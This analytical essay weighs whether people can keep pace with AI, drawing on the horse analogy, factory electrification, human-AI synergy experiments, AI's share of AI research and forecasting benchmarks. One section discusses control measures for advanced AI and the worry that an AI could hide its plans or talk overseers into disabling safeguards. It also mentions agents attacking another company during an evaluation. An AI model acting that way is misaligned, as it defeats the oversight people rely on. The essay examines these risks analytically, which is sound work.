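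In 1983 Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would diminish in the same way that tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

A recent version comes from Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, who argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) quotes him as saying that steam engines arrived around 1700 and improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries. That would make them about nine times as good after 120 years and 38 times after 200. He writes that horses didn't notice for the first 120 years, and that 90 percent of those in the United States then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

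The counts in the table don't support the dates. They fell by about 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and a fall of nearly 90 percent took from 1915 to 1960. Forty-five years is still quick compared with the two centuries before, but it's long enough for a farmer to retire and leave the decision about tractors to his children.

Jones's main idea, that steady progress can lead to a fairly sudden change in who wins, doesn't depend on the exact dates. The Elo formula illustrates it. Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points a year on a player whose strength stays the same. Its expected score rises from 10 percent to 90 percent as it goes from about 380 points behind to 380 points ahead, which takes about 15 years. If it started 2,000 points behind, the player would have noticed very little for the first 32 years.

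Jones also gives the example of a chart, described by Conffab, of technical questions at Anthropic from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The number that staff answered each month gradually declined, while the number that AI answered began to rise sharply in October 2024 and passed the human figure by early 2025. The total also rose, so easier access to answers seems to have led people to ask questions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Answering questions was also only part of those employees' jobs, whereas pulling was nearly all of a farm horse's work.

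AI has not replaced radiologists so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because AI would obviously do better within five years. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but according to Prospect it also employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Narayanan writes in his slides that radiologists' continued employment doesn't seem to be due to any identified capability at which they beat AI, and that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Radiologists could also be where horses were in 1900, working with better ploughs but not yet replaced by tractors. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of radiologists.

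People differ from horses in several ways that matter here. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people can own capital and vote. A person who owns shares in a robot company benefits when robots improve, and voters can tax the company's profits and share them out. Employers also don't decide how many people there will be, the way farmers decided how many horses to keep. Unlike horses, which had no say in whether farmers bought tractors, people can choose their tools.

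These differences are a good reason to doubt that people would disappear as horses did, but a weaker reason to think that people would keep their influence. Many people own almost nothing that would rise in value with AI, and office workers may have little more say than horses had in what their employers buy. Votes offer more protection, but governments have also listened to ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Votes might protect people less if that need went away.

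People can also be needed for only a small part of a task. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, vlovich123 argued that cars replaced horses rather than working alongside them, and that the best chess players are now computers without human oversight. Another commenter replied that no computer had ever turned up to play him unless a person arranged it. A third answered that, by the same logic, grandmasters need oversight from aeroplanes, because most of them couldn't reach a tournament without one. People do have to set up a chess computer, but that doesn't improve its moves.

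The United States had about 7 million horses again by 2017, according to the American Horse Council. People keep most of them for riding, racing and company. The horses live well when people are fond of them, which is close to the future Butler imagined for us in 1863.

### Electric motors and the speed of diffusion

Even if AI could do most human work, it might take a long time to change how people live. The usual example is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity didn't begin to rise quickly until then. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the delay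 at about 40 years.

Electricity was slow to help factories because they had been designed around steam engines. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, and the whole system had to turn even if only one of them was in use. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which gave them little advantage, according to an O'Reilly interview about the normal-technology view. The large gains came when owners put a separate motor on each machine and arranged the machines to suit the work, often in a new building. Owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to switch quickly.

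Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will follow a similar path from new methods to products, then to early use, and then to changes in how organisations work. Each stage has its own delays, and later stages produce the experience needed to improve the products. Second Thoughts compares AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of playing itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which date back about 20 years and needed painstaking trials on real roads. Hospitals also have reasons for caution. The software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

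Alexander's main reply is that the fastest adopters matter more than the average. The AI Futures Project thinks the three groups that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so they can put a new system to work on research immediately. A government office that refuses to use AI may not slow anything down if the officials above it already use AI. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

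Alexander, a doctor himself, also thinks hospitals' caution about sepsis software tells us little about chatbots, because a hospital had to buy that software, connect it to its records and train its staff, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. "Clinical decisions" could cover much more than diagnosis, so the figures may not conflict, but they give very different impressions of how far medicine has changed.

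The same problem affects figures for the whole population. A survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. By August 2025, about 55 percent used it, and it accounted for nearly 6 percent of work hours. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that adoption has continued to spread worldwide.

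AI as Normal Technology warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Alexander doubts that hours of use are the right measure, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed shopping. A single short session can also matter. Several news outlets reported in 2025 that an AI might have suggested the formula for President Trump's tariffs, though the government denied this.

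Both sides could accept that the electrification example has a weakness. An AI might help redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do, or it might fit into an existing job as a new employee does. Second Thoughts raises this possibility and adds that firms willing to move quickly could take business from cautious ones, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

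Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who write as if artificial general intelligence could dissolve any human institution. Courts, markets and government departments can get in the way, but they also settle disputes and decide who may do what, and people would still want those things done however intelligent AI became. This argument supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how fast most of society will change. It does less to answer Alexander's worry about a few AI companies, which could move very quickly while the courts stayed as they were.

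Slow diffusion also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and people who use it. If most people take decades to use AI well, only a small group keeps up with it for most of that time, and everyone else falls behind both that group and the machines. Butler's man with a steamer ticket had the same advantage over his neighbours.

### Whose ends the tool serves

A tool extends its user's power only while it does what the user wants. If someone crossed out 53rd Street in Otto's notebook and wrote in the address of a shop, Otto would trust the entry and go to the shop. The notebook would work just as smoothly, but it would extend the shopkeeper's power rather than Otto's. AI can fail people in this way without having aims of its own. An AI that manages a warehouse extends the power of the company that owns it, and the people it directs may have less control over their day than before.

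Advanced AI could also leave humans behind by pursuing aims that no one chose. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent that without first making AI share human values. As Second Thoughts summarises their proposals, developers would test systems before release, monitor them in use, give them only the abilities their job requires, add automatic cut-offs, and have simpler, more trusted AIs watch the advanced ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to produce many more such methods, since businesses don't want software they can't control. In AI as Normal Technology, they say that controlling AI this way doesn't seem particularly hard.

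Alexander agrees that such methods are valuable for AI near the human level but doubts that they would work against something much more capable. The AI Futures Project reply compares them to ordinary computer security, which works well against common criminals. An intelligence agency needs good passwords too, but it also has to worry that its own employees may be spies. Unlike a plough, an AI that can make plans and hide them raises the same kind of concern, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company during an evaluation.

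History can't establish that AI is just another tool, because AI will be a tool only if people can keep it working for them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, calling their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

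## Whether people still add anything to what AI does alone

If people keep up with AI by using it, a person with an AI should do better than the same AI alone. Otherwise the person adds nothing to the AI's results. Researchers have compared the two in chess, in medicine and in more than a hundred smaller experiments, and some evidence from AI research itself appeared in 2026.

### Augmentation and synergy

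Suppose a doctor gets 74 of 100 diagnoses right without help, and an AI gets 90 right by itself. When the doctor uses the AI and makes the final decision, 76 of the diagnoses are right.

The doctor scored 74 alone and 76 with the AI. This is augmentation, because the doctor did better with the AI than without it. Synergy would require the pair to also beat the AI, which scored 90 alone. Someone who knew no medicine and copied out the AI's answers would have scored 90, far more than they could have scored unaided, without contributing anything themselves.

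The pair's score depends on which of the AI's answers the doctor changes:

pair = p + (1 − p) × r − p × s

- p is the share of cases that the AI gets right, here 0.90.
- r is the share of the AI's mistakes that the doctor corrects.
- s is the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones.

If an AI got 90 of 100 cases right, a doctor who corrected 3 of its 10 mistakes but spoiled 17 of its right answers would end up with 76. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, r the share of its mistakes that a person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils, the pair beats the AI only if (1 − p) × r is greater than p × s. That means r has to be more than 9 times s when the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and more than 99 times s when it is right 99 percent of the time. So as an AI improves, the people who check its answers have to get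 much better at telling the wrong ones from the right ones, or else stop changing them.

A weaker partner can still add a lot. If the doctor's mistakes were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong in only 2.6 percent of cases (0.26 × 0.10). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in about 97 percent of cases, but knowing that is difficult.

### Chess played by people with engines

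After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. In June 1998 he played six such games against Veselin Topalov, and the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The machines seem to have cancelled out his advantage in calculation. But neither player faced a computer alone, so we can't tell from the match whether the people added anything.

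In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and chess programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had been no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He thought the amateurs won because they were good at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

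By 2014 the advantage looked smaller. Kevin Kelly reported that mixed teams won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and engines alone won 42. If you toss a fair coin 95 times, you will get a split at least that uneven about 30 percent of the time. The totals are also hard to interpret without knowing how many teams of each kind entered and who played whom.

Engines kept improving, and the best are now several hundred Elo points above the world champion. A person who overrules one of these engines is nearly always making a mistake. Commentators' estimates of when people stopped adding anything range from about 2013 to the late 2010s. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the rules allow engines, still has human champions. But players draw almost every game in the finals, so they have little chance to show that they add anything. If both sides play nearly perfectly,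 neither a human nor an engine partner can turn draws into wins.

This evidence is weak by the standards of a medical trial. The entrants were self-selected, their computers differed in power, and a person had often prepared the openings even for the entries that counted as pure engines. Still, the early results suggest that people could improve a chess engine's play for at least eight years after an engine had beaten the world champion.

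### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and most had several conditions, which gave 370 results in total. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations, so that tasks with different scoring could be averaged together.

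In the experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person and AI |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

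The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is unlikely to be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often involves some work that needs human insight and some routine work that an AI can do just as well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

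The last two rows of the table matter most to the argument about keeping up. One set of experiments, which used the same setup for several tasks, shows how much the results can differ.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. People knew enough about the birds to recognise many of its mistakes, and people and AI together did better than either alone. People did little better than guessing on the hotel reviews, and they apparently couldn't tell when to trust the AI either. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the formula above, since people who know a subject well should have a higher r and a lower s.

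If that pattern holds, synergy occurs mostly while people are still better than the AI at the task. If an AI improved from 73 to 95 percent accuracy at identifying birds, that task would move from the fourth row of the first table to the fifth. But this is an inference from comparing different tasks, because none of these experiments followed a single task as the AI improved.

The average may be too pessimistic about what people add. The review leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. It also compares each pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and luck may have raised that score, so the standard is slightly too high. And in over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but that comes from four results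 and could easily be chance. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect future jobs to consist of checking an AI's answers one at a time, so most of these experiments didn't test the arrangement they have in mind.

Most of the AI in that review was also of older kinds, built to classify or predict. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error overlap with those of the first review, so these results don't show that synergy has become rarer. But much more capable AI hasn't made it common.

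Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used to test for synergy, because the other experimenters never measured how well the AI did alone. The remaining results, more than nine-tenths of the total, can show whether AI helps people but not whether people add anything to what AI does alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work, which gives some support to the view that people will find new roles. But they tested many features of the experiments, and the evidence that this one matters is fairly weak. The experimenters who divided the work may also have chosen tasks that suited that arrangement. And the review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of them probably tested models that companies have since replaced.

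### Doctors with and without a language model

The invented example of the doctor is close to a real trial. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases to work through in an hour (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

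The median score was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Access to GPT-4 gave the doctors almost no benefit, even though it outperformed them when it worked alone. Many of the doctors in the study had little experience with it, and 14 of the 50 had used it once at most. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. GPT-4's score also comes from only three runs through the cases, and its lead over the doctors who lacked it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points.

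Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that a model should diagnose patients by itself. In their trial, other doctors had already examined the patients and summarised what mattered. In a clinic, someone has to gather that information, which can mean noticing that a patient is hiding how much they drink. The trial therefore compared participating doctors with GPT-4 on one part of the job, probably the part that suits a language model best.

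A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on what to do for a patient, such as which treatment to begin. The results, published in 2025, were more favorable to the doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, which is augmentation, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was still no sign of synergy.

Later trials have mostly tested whether AI helps doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, although Sánchez selected the studies himself and didn't aim to find every one. The best results he reports are for detecting abnormalities in images. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans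 by 44 percent. In a trial of colonoscopies, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

Those improvements are valuable to patients whether or not they count as synergy. But neither trial had a group in which the AI worked alone. A colonoscopy trial couldn't easily include one, since someone has to guide the instrument. That person may be indispensable even if they are no better than the AI at seeing growths.

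Augmentation can also rise because people get worse at working without AI. In a study Sánchez describes, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterward. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the drop is only a warning sign. In the example at the start, if the doctor's unaided score fell from 74 to 70 while the pair stayed at 76, augmentation would triple from 2 points to 6, though patients would be no better off. AI can also improve people's unaided work, as when grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero and then used them without it.

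### The human share of AI research

AI research matters more to this argument than medicine does, because recursive self-improvement depends on how much of that research AI can do. Most of the figures come from AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so people need evidence from inside the companies. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and the companies have commercial reasons to want their models to look capable.

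OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers worked. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release systems. Very little of the agents' text was high-level planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a decision that changes a whole project may take only one sentence.

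The figure for interventions is self-reported, and an AI classifier did the counting. An intervention might be a crucial idea or a reminder to save a file. OpenAI says agents need significant steering to succeed, especially on harder tasks, but the count alone doesn't establish how many would have failed without it.

Anthropic's figures, also self-reported, use a different measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The scale, from Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher, but none is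 at level 5.

Anthropic had its own models make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. An independent rater might have given different numbers. Even if the ratings are right, they measure who does most of the work, and a project may succeed because of a person who did 5 percent of it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Most of them work at universities or the UK AI Security Institute. The group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, so it isn't neutral about the idea of AI as normal technology, but it published its reviews and most of its records. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model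 for tables of data could detect that new data no longer resembles its training data. They gave each question to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical faults, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered the researchers' survey had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

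The papers were still bad, with one scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the scientists' initial ones, but dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. In the project on personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

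Over fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the problems that the scientists raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and it went wrong in much the same ways.

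Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. Companies may get a long way by having agents improve things that a computer can score, since agents have already beaten experts at several tasks of that kind. The models tested are also no longer the newest. But the agents were good at engineering and failed in their judgement, which is what we would expect if people's contribution is moving from doing research to directing it.

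### A new role or a shrinking one

On the hopeful interpretation, people will keep choosing goals and judging results while AI does more of the work in between. Narayanan predicts this change, and much of the evidence from 2026 fits it. At Anthropic, reviewing code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the second review of human-AI experiments, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while people wrote the inclusion rules and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

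On the other interpretation, choosing and judging are the next tasks that AI will take over. People could once usefully check a chess engine's moves too, until the engines became too good. AI already does some of the judging in research. Mint reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If AI reviewers can spot most of the flaws in a paper, the agents in the NeurIPS test may have needed only to get better at acting on criticism, which a developer could perhaps train them to do.

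It isn't clear yet that they can, though. Both papers deserved rejection, so we don't know whether the AI reviewer could recognise a good paper or would have rejected any paper.

Both interpretations predict that, for some time, AI will lead a growing share of the work and people will spend more of their time supervising, so Anthropic's index would rise either way. To tell the interpretations apart, someone would have to measure how much difference people make at each stage, and repeat the measurement as models improve.

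A company could test whether people still add anything by randomly assigning several hundred similar research projects to four groups. In the first, AI would work alone. In the second, a person would choose the question and the plan. In the third, a person would judge the results along the way and decide when to start again. In the fourth, a second AI would do that judging, to check whether the project needed a person or just another opinion. Experts would grade the final results without knowing which group each project was in.

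Suppose 40 percent of projects succeed with AI alone and 65 percent succeed when a person judges the results, so the person adds 25 points. A better model then raises the success rate for AI alone to 60 percent. If projects with a human judge now succeed 85 percent of the time, people still add 25 points, and their role has lasted so far. If those projects succeed only 62 percent of the time, people add 2 points, and their role has almost gone. One such comparison wouldn't settle much, but the trend over four or five generations of models would.

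Companies could also use work they already do to measure how often human intervention is necessary. OpenAI currently counts only how often people step in. On tasks where failure is harmless, it could sometimes stop a researcher from intervening and see whether the agent succeeds anyway.

People may be useful for preventing rare disasters, which average scores would miss. A reviewer might wrongly reject 5 good changes to a program out of 1,000 but stop one that would have leaked every customer's records. That reviewer would lower the average score slightly but still be well worth having. A fair test would have to count serious failures separately, and would need many more projects to find any.

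Choosing goals also depends only partly on skill. An AI might become better than any scientist at picking questions that lead to discoveries, and the experiment could detect that. But when a patient chooses a shorter life with less pain over a longer one with more pain, the choice is right partly because it's the patient's own. People could keep the authority to make such choices long after they stopped improving results. They would stay in charge as long as AI systems and their owners kept accepting people's decisions.

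Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results would begin to show how the performance of AI working alone changes from model to model. Nobody has announced a matching series of tests in which people work with the same models on the same questions.

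## How close people are to the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion

People might also keep up with AI on tasks they already do about as well as possible, because even a far more capable AI couldn't beat them by much. Narayanan and Kapoor think many important tasks are like this, and in April 2025 they named two. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

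Forecasting and persuasion matter to people who fear superintelligence because an AI that foresaw wars much better than any government, or could talk its overseers into switching off its safeguards, would have a lot of power. The prediction that AI will never do much better than people at these tasks has no end date, so evidence could refute it but never finally confirm it.

### What irreducible error means

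Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion both have a high irreducible error and that trained people are already close to it. In forecasting, error can be measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

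Suppose an event's true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36, or 0.22. No forecast has a better expected score than 0.21. In general, if p is the true probability and f is the forecast:

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

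The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is what a better forecaster could remove.

An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while luck can change the score on a single question by 0.40, so it takes many questions to tell a perfect forecaster from a slightly worse one. The forecaster who says 0.7 would need about 340 questions like this one before their expected lead was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

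The floor also depends on what forecasters know. Suppose a new poll comes out before the event. Half the time it should move the probability to 0.9, and half the time to 0.5, so the average is still 0.7. The floor is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.17. Forecasters who have seen the poll can reach that score, but without it even the cleverest can't expect to beat 0.21. With perfect information the floor would be zero, but some information may be impossible to get. For example, weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

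So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works only if trained people already make nearly the best use of the information they have, and AI can't get much more out of the public record than they can. The second condition is doubtful. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen reports that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A person could do the same, but few would spend a week researching one question.

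### The argument over the ceiling

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen their example well, and that there might not be much room for improvement in forecasting. But he pointed out that the apparent limit had moved repeatedly. In 1980, he wrote, Narayanan and Kapoor would have put it at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, who did better, so the two would have put the limit at the best individuals in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without tools in 2020. He made the same argument about persuasion, writing that someone who had only ever seen their own village wouldn't have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

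In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the biological limit they thought he had assumed. They also argued that the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple compared with those in chess, so a well-trained team with simple tools can reach almost all of the achievable accuracy.

Alexander's history is a good reason to distrust any claim that today's best is the limit. But in most of his examples, people improved through better methods, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their answer also depends on what counts as a simple tool. A spreadsheet does, but a frontier language model surely doesn't. A team that could use the best AI forecaster could copy its answers and never fall behind, which would make the prediction almost impossible to refute.

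In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses the best evidence for a low ceiling, a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on events, did only 3 percent better than simple statistical models at forecasting sports and 6 percent better at forecasting film takings. The simple models may already have been close to the best possible.

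Alexander replied that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain, so even a real advance in forecasting them looks small. In the same study, a model that used the teams' records beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market beat the records model by another 0.4 points, half the gain from using the records. Alexander was about 70 percent confident that AI would go far beyond the best human forecasters.

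### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on two kinds of yes-or-no questions. A program generates the "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events.

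According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. The 0.02 gap is larger than it looks. If the superforecasters had achieved the lowest possible score, GPT-4.5's forecasts would typically have been about 14 percentage points off from the true probabilities, because the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14. But nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 was irreducible, so we can't tell from these scores how close people are to the limit.

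The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language model was 0.017 behind superforecasters, about a year's progress at the recent rate. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026.

It happened sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. AI may have an advantage on these questions because they require looking up a lot of data.

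"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. If the xAI and Google systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The results fit either a tie or a small human lead.

The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024. When the institute compared them with the latest models earlier in 2026, the two groups hadn't answered any of the same questions, so it had to adjust their scores for the difficulty of the questions. The institute acknowledges that such comparisons become less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

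Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams, so a tie with individuals in 2024 doesn't test it very well.

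Another problem is that entrants can see the market price on market questions. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it did little more than repeat them. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices. None of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster forecast came closest.

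This may mean that the prices are near the floor, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or just that many entrants copied them. Either way, an AI and a group of people that both stay close to the same price will get similar scores, which are little evidence of which would forecast better without the price.

### Live contests in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a newer comparison called FutureEval, in which AI systems compete with professional forecasters on questions about science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI. Nobody knows the answers when the competitors make their forecasts, so a model can't have learned them in training. When Metaculus (2026) launched the benchmark in February, it projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027.

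*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
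| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 could easily be due to chance. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 percent of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

This contest is the closest of these to the one Narayanan and Kapoor described, because the human side was a trained team. But the team may have used more than simple tools. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the professionals needed a language model to tie, the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view that people and their tools improve together, but it is weaker support for this prediction.

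The result that attracted the most attention came from a different Metaculus competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat hundreds of entrants, including four AI start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

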